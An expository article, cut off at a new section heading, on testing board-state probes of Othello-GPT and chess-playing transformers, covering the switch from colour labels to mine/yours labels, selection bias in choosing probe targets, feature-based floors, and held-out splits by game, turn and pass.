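# Held-out games, board regions and positions as tests of board-state probes

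## Othello-GPT, board-state probes and the choice of what to decode

A board-state probe is a small classifier that reads the position on a game board from the internal activity of a neural network. Interpretability researchers use such probes to study what networks compute between input and output. The network is given only lists of moves, never a board, so an accurate probe is evidence that the network itself computes the position. Much of the work on these probes uses Othello because its rules are short, a simple program can compute the true board after any list of moves, and there are far too many possible games for a network to memorise.

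Researchers must choose what the probe should predict. For an occupied square, the label could be the disc's colour or whether the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. Switching from the first kind of label to the second once turned a negative result into a positive one on the same network.

### The game

Othello is a game for two players, Black and White, played on an 8-by-8 board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with two discs of each colour on the four centre squares, and Black moves first. Under World Othello's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a player must place a disc so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal row between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. Every disc trapped this way flips to the player's colour. A player who has no such move must pass,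 and the opponent moves again. Passing is not allowed otherwise. The game ends when neither side can move, which can happen before the board is full. Each move fills one empty square and discs never leave the board, so a game has at most 60 moves.

The sample game in the official rules shows how quickly colours change. Black opens at C4, which turns the white disc on D4 black. White replies at C3, which turns it white again. D4 is full from the start, so nobody can play there and its colour depends entirely on moves made elsewhere. Occupancy is much simpler, because a square outside the centre is full exactly when somebody has played there.

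### The network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from the moves so far. It is a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, with 8 layers, 8 attention heads in each layer and a vector of 512 numbers for each move. It has 25.3 million parameters, according to *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), which still uses it as a testbed. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. No token represents the player's colour or a pass.

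The training data were 20 million synthetic games, made of legal but otherwise random moves. Nothing in them stated the rules or showed a board. On games outside the training set, the network's first choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained copy. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opens at C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still 0.02%. (A version that learned from championship games instead made more mistakes.)

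The network's input has no token for a pass. Until a player passes, the player to move follows from whether the number of moves so far is even or odd. After one pass, this rule gives the wrong player, and the pass can be inferred only from the position. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, ran the released network on 1,000 new random games and found that it predicted a legal move in 99.94% of positions overall and in 98.67% of positions after a pass. The network reads at most 59 moves, because nothing remains to predict after the sixtieth.

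### Activations and probes

For each move in a list, every layer of the network produces a vector of 512 numbers, called activations. The layer takes the move's current vector, adds the outputs of its attention heads, which bring in information from earlier moves, and then adds the output of a small feed-forward network. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. No layer has access to later moves, so the vector at move *t* depends only on moves 1 to *t*.

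A probe takes the vector *x* from one layer and predicts the state of one square. Li and colleagues define their linear probe as

*p* = softmax(*Wx*),

where *W* holds three rows of 512 weights. The product *Wx* gives three weighted sums, one for each possible label, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. Every square has its own weights, and so does every layer. A full set for one layer therefore has 64 × 3 × 512 = 98,304 weights. The nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer:

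*p* = softmax(*W*₁ ReLU(*W*₂*x*)),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In both cases training adjusts the weights of the probe and leaves the network as it was. The probe's answer is the label with the highest probability, and its accuracy is the share of squares it gets right on positions outside its training data.

One reason to prefer a linear probe, even though a nonlinear one can do everything it can and more, is a common hypothesis about how networks store information. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains it, a network represents a feature of its input as a direction in the space of its activations. A linear probe that works has found such a direction. A nonlinear probe can combine several features itself, so its success doesn't show how much of the computation happened in the network and how much in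 the probe.

### Absolute and relative targets

The rules of the game determine exactly one board from the list of moves so far, *h*, so *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats the board as a function of *h*. A probe's target is likewise a function, *T*(*h*, *s*), which assigns a label to square *s* after the moves in *h*. Li and colleagues used an absolute target, labelling each square black, white or empty. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used a relative target, labelling each square mine, yours or empty, where "mine" means that the disc belongs to the player to move.

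The first two moves of the sample game show the difference:

| Position | To move | D4, absolute | D4, relative | E5, absolute | E5, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Black | white | yours | white | yours |
| After Black plays C4 | White | black | yours | white | mine |
| After White plays C3 | Black | white | yours | white | yours |

The disc on D4 flips twice and keeps the same relative label throughout, while the disc on E5 never flips but changes its relative label at every move. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert between color labels and relative labels, so both describe the game equally accurately.

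"Relative" labels can be defined by timestep or by the player to move, and the two definitions differ only in games where somebody passes. Nanda and colleagues use the timestep, so black discs are "mine" at odd steps and "yours" at even ones. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) does the same but calls the labels "current" and "opponent". After a pass, the two definitions give opposite labels for every disc on the board until a second pass makes them agree again.

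### How a change of target reversed a conclusion

Probe scores need a baseline, and the simplest is to guess "empty" for every square. Li and colleagues report the error rate of this guess as 52.95% in their main text but 47% in a footnote. After *t* moves the board has 60 − *t* empty squares, which averages 30 out of 64, or 46.9%, over moves 1 to 59. The guess is therefore right about 47% of the time and wrong about 53% of the time, so the footnote gives the accuracy as the error rate. Garg reports an accuracy of 0.46 for the same baseline. Nanda and colleagues add a stronger baseline, which picks the most frequent colour for each square at each timestep and reaches 61.8% accuracy.

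Li and colleagues tried the linear probe first. On the network trained with synthetic games, its error rate was 20.4% at the best layer. The same kind of probe had error rates of 26.7% to 28.9% on an untrained network, so training seemed to have added little. The nonlinear probe's error rate fell to 1.7% in the seventh layer of the trained network but stayed above 25% on the untrained one. They concluded, reasonably given their evidence, that Othello-GPT represents the board, but in a form that is nonlinear "in an essential way".

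Nanda and colleagues used the same trained weights but changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty". A linear probe then reached 99.6% accuracy, higher than the nonlinear probe trained on "black", "white" and "empty". Garg repeated the comparison in 2026 with smaller probing datasets. The table gives the accuracy at the best or selected layer in each case.

| Probe and target | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues | Garg |
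|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 79.6% | 75.0% | 74.5% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 98.3% | 98.7% | 89.2% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | not measured | 99.6% | 98.6% |

The three sets of numbers differ, although they come from the same trained network. Garg had only about 4,700 positions per square for fitting and regards his accuracies as lower bounds. Nanda and colleagues do not explain the other gap, of almost five points between the first two linear results, but it is small compared with the difference that the labels make.

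Both findings can hold at once. Suppose the network stores a number *m* for some occupied square, which is +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and a number *q*, which is +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black when the product of *m* and *q* is +1. No weighted sum of *m* and *q* separates the two cases in which the product is +1 from the two in which it is −1. A linear probe for "black" must therefore fail on this pair of numbers, even though a linear probe for "mine" could read off *m*. A hidden layer is enough to compute the product, which would explain why the nonlinear probe did well with the absolute labels.

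The accuracy of the linear probes also fits this account. Occupancy is easy to read linearly. When Nanda and colleagues probed only for whether squares were empty, their probe was right 98.9% of the time after the attention heads of the first layer. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would get all of the 47% of squares that are empty and half of the remaining 53%, or about 73.5% overall. The linear probes of Nanda and colleagues and of Garg did barely better than that on the absolute target, so most of their apparent ability to read the board could come from detecting occupancy and guessing colour.

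Nanda and colleagues report 34% to 37% accuracy for a linear probe on an untrained network. This baseline is hard to use because a probe that always answered "empty" would score higher. Li and colleagues' figures for untrained networks, which correspond to accuracies of 71% to 73%, are more plausible, since even random weights preserve some information about which squares have appeared in the input.

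Nanda and colleagues took the episode as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network, since the colours of the discs seem the obvious thing to ask about to a human observer. They also doubt that "linear" is a property of the network alone, because it depends on which variable the researcher has in mind. Suppose a neuron's activation equalled the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance, or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity used in Newton's law of gravitation.

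But while a poor choice of target can hide a representation, a sufficiently lucky one might make a probe seem to find a representation that isn't there. Deciding whether to swap the two colours at each of the 59 move numbers alone allows 2⁵⁹ targets, including black/white and the timestep version of mine/yours. Most of the others would occur to nobody, but a researcher (or a program) could try a fair number of them and keep whichever gave the highest accuracy.

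The evidence for mine/yours goes beyond its probe's accuracy. The game is symmetric between the players, some attention heads in Othello-GPT attend only to every other move, and editing the activations along the probe's directions changes the predicted moves as expected. Li and colleagues had already made such edits work with their own probe, even for boards that no legal game can reach. Still, Nanda and colleagues say the argument from symmetry came "in hindsight", and the next proposed target may have only high accuracy to support it. The usual test on new games of the same kind guards against a probe that has memorised its training examples. It guards much less against a target that happens to fit a regularity in those games, because the new games will share it. This leaves open which held-out data would show that a target found by trying several was a lucky fit.

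## How a target can fit the probing dataset instead of the network

When a researcher tries many targets and keeps the one with the highest accuracy, the winning score may be high partly by luck. The winning target may also be easy to predict from simple features of the moves, regardless of what the network has computed from them. Testing the winner on new games of the same kind corrects for luck but doesn't rule out a target that is easy to predict from the moves.

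### The best of many scores

A target's accuracy on a finite set of games differs a little from its accuracy on all games of that kind. For a single target fixed in advance, these errors average out to zero. When the researcher picks the target with the highest of many scores, the error is positive on average, because a lucky error can raise a target to the top. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (McLatchie and Vehtari, 2023) defines selection-induced bias as the estimated performance of the selected candidate minus its true performance.

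As an illustration, suppose a researcher scores 50 targets on 200 selection games. All the targets are equally good, and their errors are independent. A probe's accuracy varies from game to game with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so its average over 200 games has a standard error of 5/√200, or 0.35 points. The largest of 50 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.25 on average. The winner's score is therefore too high by about

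2.25 × 5/√200 = 0.8 points,

although there is nothing to choose between the targets.

These numbers are invented, but 5 points is about the right size. Garg resampled 200 test games to get a 95% interval of 73.8% to 75.2% for the linear black/white probe, which implies a standard deviation of about 5 points per game. The calculation has to be based on the number of games because errors on squares and positions from the same game tend to be correlated. Treating all 200 × 59 × 64 = 755,200 predictions as independent would give an 80% accurate probe a standard error of 0.05 points and miss most of the bias.

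The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, put the expected largest draw at 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16. They study a similar kind of selection, in which language models rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of questions. In their model, only the part of the error that differs between candidates creates the bias. An error common to all candidates, such as the rise in every target's score when the selection games happen to be easy, does not affect which one wins. Othello targets agree on all the empty squares, so the bias in a real search should be smaller than in the example. If the errors of the 50 targets in the example had a correlation of 0.75, the bias would fall by half, to 0.4 points.

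The bias is smaller still when the targets differ in true accuracy. If the true accuracies of the 50 targets had a standard deviation of 5 points, Hu and Tang's formula would give a bias of less than 0.1 points, because the best target would usually score highest. McLatchie and Vehtari also consider the bias negligible when one candidate is much better than the rest. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) describes it as mainly a small-sample problem that fades once one candidate is clearly ahead.

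Luck is a poor explanation for the success of mine/yours. Garg's linear probes differ by 24 points between the two targets. For normally distributed errors with standard error σ, the expected maximum of *K* errors is at most σ√(2 ln *K*), whether or not they are independent. With σ = 0.35 points and all 2⁵⁹ ways of swapping the colours by move number, this limit is 3.2 points. The normal approximation is rough this far into the tail, but the 24-point gap is more than seven times the limit. Luck could easily explain a half-point difference between two newly proposed targets, though.

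Selection overfits much more when the selection set is small. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the final score on the selection set exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Their loops used the same questions for many rounds. A researcher who looks at the scores, thinks of another target and tries again on the same games does something similar. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, argue that low variance is at least as important as lack of bias in a selection criterion, because noise allows the selection to overfit.

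The remedy is to keep a third set of games for the final score. Garg fits probes on 60% of the games, uses 20% to choose the layer and the type of probe, and scores the chosen probe once on the remaining 20%. The same split would work for choosing a target. It removes the bias on average, but the final score can still be imprecise. In Hu and Tang's experiments, 64 fresh questions were enough to remove the average bias in the reported gain, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. The test games can also be used only once, because a researcher who tries another target after a disappointing test score is using those games to choose the target.

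### When simple features predict the labels

Suppose a probe could read from the activations only which player placed each disc. Many discs still have their original colour or have flipped back to it, so the probe would beat chance at predicting whether a disc is black or white even if the network had never computed a flip.

This is a general problem with probes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the example of a part-of-speech probe that relies on how common each word is. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compared ordinary linear probes for concepts with probes deliberately trained on features that only tend to accompany those concepts. The ordinary probes often reached high accuracy while relying heavily on such features.

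A split of the dataset can separate two targets, *T*₁ and *T*₂, only if it contains rows on which they disagree, where a row is one square in one position. If *T*₁(*h*, *s*) = *T*₂(*h*, *s*) on every row used for fitting and testing, the labels are identical, so the same training procedure produces the same probe with the same score for both targets. More data of that kind won't help. If the concern is a correlate such as placement, the split needs rows on which the correlate no longer predicts the label.

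For example, the timestep and player-to-move definitions of mine/yours give the same labels in games without passes. If only a few games contain passes, the rows where the definitions differ may barely affect average accuracy. If two targets disagree on a share *d* of the test rows, switching between them changes any given probe's accuracy by at most *d*. When they disagree on 1% of rows, a probe that follows the wrong target perfectly still scores 99%. Researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for the rows where the targets disagree.

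It also matters whether the fitting data include some rows where the two targets disagree. If they do, the researcher can train one probe for each target and see which target is easier to decode. If all the disagreeing rows are in the test set, both targets produce the same probe, and its predictions on those rows show which target it matches. The second design tests how the probe generalises, because its weights could not adjust to the disagreement during training.

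To test whether a probe relies on placement, one could score it only on discs whose present colour differs from their colour when placed. A probe that relied entirely on placement would get all of these wrong.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

A researcher can also measure how well the simple features alone predict the target. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a language model has seen benchmark questions in training, argues that a probe's accuracy is meaningful only relative to a declared control. Its controls include the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences between the two sets of questions being compared.

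Garg turns this idea into a scale. The floor is the accuracy that a classifier reaches from a stated set of simple features. The ceiling is the accuracy possible from the full input, and the headroom is the difference between them. A probe's normalised score is

*U* = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

*U* is 0 when the probe does only as well as the simple features and 1 when it recovers everything the input determines. It is negative when the probe scores below the floor. A probe's accuracy is evidence of something beyond the simple features only if it exceeds the floor. For Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, since the moves determine the board.

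Garg uses three sets of features, each of which includes the one before:

- Position consists of the square's location and the move number.
- Recency adds whether the square was among the last four moves, which player moved there, and how far the square is from the last move.
- Placement adds whether anyone has ever played on the square, which player did, and how many moves ago. This amounts to the board as it would look if discs never flipped.

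The table gives the floors and the normalised scores of three probes, whose raw accuracies are in the column headings.

| Features | Floor, black/white | Floor, mine/yours | *U*, linear black/white (0.745) | *U*, nonlinear black/white (0.892) | *U*, linear mine/yours (0.986) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Recency | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Placement | 0.80 | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.45 | 0.92 |

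The position floor agrees with the 61.8% baseline of Nanda and colleagues, which uses the same information. Much of the jump from 66% to 80% comes from occupancy, because only the placement features show for certain whether a square is full. Knowing which squares are full and guessing the colours would give about 73%, so knowing who placed each disc adds about 7 points.

The linear black/white probe recovers a third of the headroom above the floor set by position alone, but none above the placement floor. Its accuracy of 0.745 is lower than one can get from a board on which discs never flip. The nonlinear black/white probe recovers 72% of the headroom above the position floor, but only 45% above the placement floor. The choice of floor hardly matters for the linear mine/yours probe, which recovers 92% of the headroom above placement. Since the placement features leave out only the flips,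 this is good evidence that the network's activations contain the effect of flips.

The comparison may be unfair to the linear probes. Garg's floors come from the best of several classifiers, and the best for placement was a set of decision trees, which can combine features in ways that a linear probe can't. When both sides use only linear classifiers, the placement floors are 0.762 for black/white and 0.803 for mine/yours. *U* for the linear black/white probe then rises from −0.30 to −0.07, so most of its apparent deficit came from the mismatch, but the probe is still below the floor. *U* for mine/yours is 0.93.

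The linear floor may be lower for black/white for the same reason that the black/white probe does poorly. Garg's features record whether the player to move or the opponent placed each disc, so getting a disc's colour from them requires the same product that a linear probe cannot compute.

A score below the floor also doesn't prove that the activations add nothing, since they might have lost some information about placement and still contain some about flips. Garg tested this by giving a linear probe both the placement features and the activations. Compared with the features alone, this raised accuracy on mine/yours from 80.8% to 98.9%, but accuracy on black/white went from 76.8% to 76.7%. The activations therefore add no linearly readable information about black/white beyond what placement provides.

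These results depend on which features count as simple. Garg points out that including a rough rule for guessing flips would raise the floor and reduce *U*. The probes' scores are also lower bounds, because Garg had so little data to fit them, so more data could increase *U*. The exact percentages therefore deserve less weight than the contrast between the targets. The floor also depends on the kind of game, so a researcher who changes the games has to estimate it again.

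A floor also cannot be used to choose between targets that differ only by a rule the features can express. Every one of Garg's feature sets includes the move number, so a sufficiently flexible classifier can convert the labels of any of the 2⁵⁹ colour-swapping targets into those of any other, and all of them should have nearly the same floor. The floors for the two targets in the table differ by no more than 0.01. Mine/yours differs from the other targets in how easily a linear probe can read it from the activations. The floor usefully shows that this reading requires information about flips, but a searched target could require the same information and still depend on a regularity that nobody thought to include among the features.

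### Splitting by pair and splitting by game

A random split can hold out individual activations or whole games. Li and colleagues paired each activation vector with the state of a square and assigned 80% of these pairs to training and 20% to validation. They report the validation errors and do not describe a separate test set. Nanda and colleagues split by game, using 3.5 million games for training, 512 to decide when to stop training and 1,000 for testing. Garg also split by game, in a 60/20/20 ratio. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports 99.4% accuracy for a probe trained on 50,000 games and tested on another 10,000.

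When researchers split by pair, positions from the same game end up in both the training and validation sets. If a dataset includes all 59 positions of a game, the chance that every pair for a given square lands in the training set is 0.8⁵⁹, or about two in a million. A validation pair from the middle of the game has a 96% chance that the position just before or just after it is in the training set. Neighbouring positions have almost the same board, so a probe could score well by learning to match features peculiar to one game with that game's labels. This is a form of data leakage, which *BRIDGE* (2026), a study of how to approve updates to clinical models, treats as a source of inflated scores separate from selection.

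The leak matters most when the probe is flexible and there are few games. Garg fitted probes on 600 games, only slightly more than the 512 numbers in each activation vector, so even a linear probe could have learned a lot about individual games. Splitting the data by pair would have been risky with so few games. With millions of games, a probe for one square has far too few weights to learn this much about more than a tiny fraction of the games.

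Li and colleagues' own results suggest that the leak did not inflate their accuracy much. A nonlinear probe should also have been able to pick out individual games from an untrained network's activations, yet it did poorly there. Nanda and colleagues held out whole games when they probed the trained network, and got slightly higher accuracy with the same target and kind of probe. If the leak had inflated Li and colleagues' accuracy much, holding out games should have lowered it.

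Splitting the data by pair could still affect how a search ranks targets. A linear probe that had learned to identify a game could reuse a disc's colour from neighbouring positions, but this would not help it predict the mine/yours label, which alternates unless the disc flips. The leak therefore favours targets whose labels change slowly during a game. It cannot explain the success of mine/yours, which it would have put at a disadvantage, but it might help another target in the search.

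Splitting by game takes no extra work and removes this problem, apart from some overlap in the openings. There are only four possible first moves, so the first position of every test game will almost certainly also be in the training data. Splitting by game does not remove regularities that run through the whole dataset. Garg's floors are evidence of this, because they are accuracies on held-out games. The classifier learned the connection between placement and colour from one set of games and reached 80% on another.

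A case outside Othello shows how much depends on what the researcher holds out. Garg re-examined Gurnee and Tegmark's probes, which predict the coordinates of places in New York City from a language model's activations. Their split kept all the places in a complex together. A classifier that used only short strings of letters from the names still explained 33% of the variance in the coordinates of held-out places, while the published probes explained 22% for the smaller model and 36% for the larger one. Garg's likely explanation is that names in different complexes share borough names and numbers. On another of their datasets, used to predict the dates of creative works, the split held out all the works of a given creator, and spelling explained only 16%. The useful cues there may have been specific to each creator, so holding out creators removed them. Holding out Othello games can likewise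 remove cues specific to a single game, but a cue tied to whose turn it is will remain, because every game has positions with Black to move and with White to move.

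## Fitting on one player's turns and testing on the other's

Holding out whole games leaves both players' turns in the training and test sets. A researcher can separate them by fitting a probe only on Black's turns and testing it only on White's. For a probe that predicts disc colour, the researcher can derive the expected result with simple algebra.

### Why a colour probe reverses

Let *c* be the colour on a square: +1 for black, −1 for white and 0 for empty. Let *p* be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The relative label is

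*r* = *cp*,

which is +1 for mine, −1 for yours and 0 for empty. Because *p*² = 1, it is also true that *c* = *rp*.

Suppose the activations encode *r* along one direction and whether the square is occupied along another. On Black's turns *c* = *r*, so a linear probe trained to predict colour will learn the direction for *r*. On White's turns *c* = −*r*, so the same probe labels every black disc white and every white disc black, although it still classifies empty squares correctly. A probe that made no mistakes on Black's turns would be right on only about 47% of squares on White's turns, all of them empty.

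Guessing the colours would be more accurate than this, so the result is easy to distinguish from an ordinary loss of accuracy. The table shows the results to expect on White's turns from a colour probe that was perfect on Black's turns.

| What the probe reads | Discs correct | All squares correct |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100% | 100% |
| Mine/yours | 0% | 47% |
| Occupancy, plus a cue to colour that exists only on Black's turns | about 50% | about 73.5% |

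The activations could also contain both *r* and *c*. The two are equal on Black's turns, so a probe trained on those turns may use a mixture, *ar* + *bc*. On White's turns this mixture equals (*b* − *a*)*c*, so the probe gets the colours right if *b* is larger than *a* and wrong if it is smaller. Success on White's turns therefore shows that colour is linearly readable, but mine/yours may be readable too.

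If the researcher fits the colour probe on both players' turns, the direction for *r* becomes useless, because a high value means black half the time and white the other half. The probe can then only find the empty squares and guess the colours, which gives the 0.735 calculated earlier. The measured figures are slightly higher, at 0.745 for Garg and between 0.744 and 0.750 in the last seven of the eight layers that Nanda and colleagues probed. Part of the difference may arise because the player who has just moved has gained discs and so tends to hold the majority, which a linear probe can use to guess colours a little better than chance.

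The lack of change in the linear colour probe's accuracy across layers also supports the explanation. Over the same seven layers, Nanda and colleagues' linear mine/yours probe improved from 94.8% to a peak of 99.6%, and their nonlinear colour probe improved from 88.6% to a peak of 98.7%. The later layers evidently contain more information about the board, but the additional information doesn't help a linear probe for colour.

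The same split can expose stranger targets that a search might turn up, such as one that uses mine/yours for the first 40 moves and black/white afterwards. On Black's turns, "mine" and "black" mean the same thing, so fitting a probe there would reveal no problem with this target. On White's turns, the probe would be right up to move 40 and wrong about every disc after that. Averaged over the game, this could look like a moderate loss of accuracy, so researchers should score each move number separately.

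However, the split does not show whether the network has computed any flips. A probe that read only whether the player to move had placed each disc would reverse in the same way. Ruling that out requires comparing the probe with a baseline that uses only who placed each disc.

### Nanda's odd and even probes

The relative target came from an experiment of this kind. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, a March 2023 blog post, Nanda writes that while studying single neurons in the network, he noticed some that were active on every other move, which meant the odd moves in some games and the even moves in others.

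He got the idea from one neuron. He ran the network on 50 games, about 3,000 positions, and averaged the boards of the 30 positions where the neuron was most active. Two neighbouring squares on a diagonal that ended in an empty square mattered, but they held white then black in some positions and black then white in others. When he reversed the colours on every other move, the square nearer the empty one always held an opponent's disc and the farther one a disc of the player to move. This arrangement makes the empty square a legal move.

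Nanda guessed that linear probes had failed because the game is turn-based and black and white as such do not matter to the network's computation. To test this, he trained three linear colour probes on four million synthetic games: one on odd moves (Black to play), one on even moves (White to play) and one on all moves. He used activations from a late layer and left out roughly the first and last five moves of each game, where the network behaved oddly. The two single-player probes reached what he calls "near perfect accuracy".

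He then applied the odd-move probe to even moves, on about 5,000 positions from 100 games. With its two colours swapped, the probe worked fairly well without retraining, though less well on the corners. The direction separating black from white in one probe was nearly the negative of that direction in the other. The algebra predicts both results if the network encodes *r*.

The swap alone cannot have produced the accuracy. A probe that gets half the discs right still gets half right after its colours are swapped. Whenever the swapped probe is right about a disc, the original probe is wrong about it, so good accuracy on discs after the swap means poor accuracy before it. The result may be weaker on the corners just because there are fewer examples, since corners are empty for most of a game.

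Nanda and colleagues later simplified the method by reversing the labels on every other move, which let them train one probe on all moves. Nanda says he could have done this from the start, but separate probes seemed easier to code.

Nanda got the idea for this target from a neuron, predicted that colour probes would work for one player at a time, and then found that they did. The target's high accuracy therefore deserves more weight than it would if he had tried many targets and kept the best. The prediction could easily have failed. Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, had also predicted that the nonlinear probe was working from an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original Othello-GPT paper, expected the representation to be truly nonlinear.

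Nanda calls his study rushed. He tested the transfer on only 100 games, and his training and test games were of the same synthetic kind. He also removed every game in which a player passed, so his results cannot show which definition of "mine" the network uses.

### Testing after a pass

The timestep and player-to-move definitions of "mine" come apart after a pass, because a pass leaves no token in the list of moves. Let *q* be the player to move according to the timestep. After *k* passes,

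*p* = *q*(−1)^*k*.

The timestep label is *cq* and the player-to-move label is *cp*, so they disagree on every disc whenever *k* is odd.

A researcher could distinguish the two definitions by fitting a mine/yours probe on games without passes, where both give identical labels, and then testing it on positions after exactly one pass. The probe's direction tracks the player to move if it matches the player-to-move labels on discs, and the timestep if it gets nearly all of them wrong.

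There are reasons to expect either result. Predicting legal moves requires tracking whose turn it really is, and the network's predictions are usually legal even after a pass (98.67% of the time in Garg's test). Right after a pass, the player who would move if turns always alternated has no legal move, so a network that ignored passes should do much worse. On the other hand, illegal predictions are about 22 times as common after a pass as overall, and some of the network's attention heads select every other move, which no longer separates the players correctly after a pass.

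The legal-move rate doesn't show which labels the probe would match. The network could encode the board by timestep in every layer and correct for the pass only when it chooses a move. The encoding could also change from one layer to another. The network can detect a pass only after it has computed enough of the board to determine that the player had no legal move, so the early layers might follow the timestep and the later ones the player. The test should therefore cover every layer and report results by the number of moves since the pass.

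The test also needs a control for the stage of the game. Nanda and colleagues found that their probes became less accurate near the end of the game. If passes are more common there, accuracy would be lower after a pass even if the pass itself had no effect. Comparing positions after a pass with positions at the same move number in games without one would remove most of this effect. If the probe tracks the player, its accuracy on discs under the timestep labels should also recover after a second pass.

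Before running the test, a researcher should check how the data represent a pass. Nanda's post describes a vocabulary of 61 tokens, including one for passing, whereas the later paper gives 60 tokens for the same network and none for a pass. If passes did take up a timestep, the two definitions would always agree and there would be nothing to test.

### Do chess networks need relative labels?

Chess players cannot pass, so the timestep always shows whose turn it is. But the results of two studies of chess networks seem to conflict on whether relative labels are necessary.

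In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained networks with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million human games from Lichess. His linear probes assign each square one of 13 labels: empty, or one of the six piece types for either side. Following Nanda and colleagues, he used relative labels, and he trained one group of probes for White's moves and another for Black's. The best probes classified 99.1% of squares correctly for the smaller network and 99.6% for the larger one, compared with about 75% for untrained networks.

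These results cannot distinguish relative labels from absolute ones, because within the group of probes for White's moves, "my pawn" always means "white pawn". Switching to absolute labels would only rename the 13 classes, and the same training would produce the same probes with the same accuracy. Karvonen says the relative target requires two groups of probes, but Nanda and colleagues showed in Othello that one group is enough if the researcher relabels the board at every move. Karvonen does not report results for one group of probes with absolute labels, a comparison that would show whether relative labels help.

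Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, used absolute labels for both sides' moves. They describe their accuracies as comparable to Karvonen's, and sometimes better. This is true mainly of the probes they trained together with the network, which were right on 98% to 100% of squares. Joint training can change the network so that absolute labels become easy to read, so these accuracies don't show what a network represents when it is trained without a probe.

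When they trained probes on a finished network, as Karvonen did, accuracy ranged from 82% to 97%. Probes on their ordinary next-token network, which was trained on 16 million Lichess games, reached 97.0%. The error rate was therefore 3.0% of squares, compared with 0.9% and 0.4% for Karvonen's two networks.

Overall accuracy also overstates how well a chess probe performs, because most squares are empty. Balogh and Jelasity therefore report a second score, restricted to squares that contain a piece or that the probe predicts contain one. For the same Lichess network it is 91.8%. All of the probe's errors fall on these squares, so they must make up about 37% of the board (the ratio of the two error rates, 3.0/8.2). A probe that knew the location and type of every piece but guessed its colour at random would score 50% on these squares and about 82% overall. The absolute probe does far better,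 so the Othello result does not carry over directly to chess.

The rules of the two games probably explain this. In Othello, swapping the colour of every disc turns Black's legal moves into White's, so the network can treat both players alike. In chess it can't, because white and black pawns move in opposite directions. A chess network has to use a pawn's colour as well as whose turn it is, and may well represent both. Chess pieces also never change colour, so once a network has identified a white knight, it can keep that label, whereas a label relative to the player whose turn it is would change at every move.

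Colour may also just be easier to guess in chess. White's pieces start at one end of the board and Black's at the other, and many stay there for much of the game. A linear probe that detects a pawn on White's starting row can label it white even if the activations contain no information about colour, so guessing colours at random is too low a baseline for chess.

Balogh and Jelasity's results on random games help a little here. As the training set grew from 500,000 to 2 million and then 10 million games, their next-token networks' score on pieces rose from 60% to 79% and then 88%. Starting positions were equally useful throughout, so the networks trained on more games must have represented something more. But this might be the location and type of the pieces rather than their colour.

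Other differences make it hard to compare the two studies directly:

- Karvonen reports the best layer, which was the sixth of 8 or the twelfth of 16. Balogh and Jelasity probe only the last of their 12 layers, which may be past the peak, so absolute labels could do better than their scores suggest.
- Karvonen's networks read standard chess notation one character at a time, including a number before each of White's moves. Balogh and Jelasity's read the starting and destination squares of each move as separate tokens, which makes it easier to follow a piece from one square to the next and perhaps to carry its colour along.
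- Balogh and Jelasity's networks have 86 million parameters, compared with 25 and 50 million for Karvonen's.

A cross-turn test on one chess network would be more informative than comparing the papers. A researcher could apply Karvonen's probes for White's moves to Black's moves and score them with both absolute and relative labels. But starting positions would complicate the result, because the pieces on White's first two rows are mostly "mine" on White's turns and mostly "yours" on Black's. A probe that relied on this pattern would do badly with relative labels even if it had also found a mine/yours direction. The researcher could get a cleaner result by fitting two sets of probes on both players' moves, one with absolute labels and one with relative labels, using the same network and layer, and comparing them on pieces near the middle of the board, where location is a weaker clue to colour.

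## Testing on games from a different source or with different rules

Fitting a probe on Black's turns and testing it on White's still uses only one kind of game. If the games are random, both players' turns share the regularities of random play. A researcher can check whether the probe depends on these regularities by testing it on games between expert players or games with other rules. Several studies have used both human and random games, but they generally trained a separate network on each kind, which doesn't test whether a probe fitted on one kind works on the other.

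### Three choices of games

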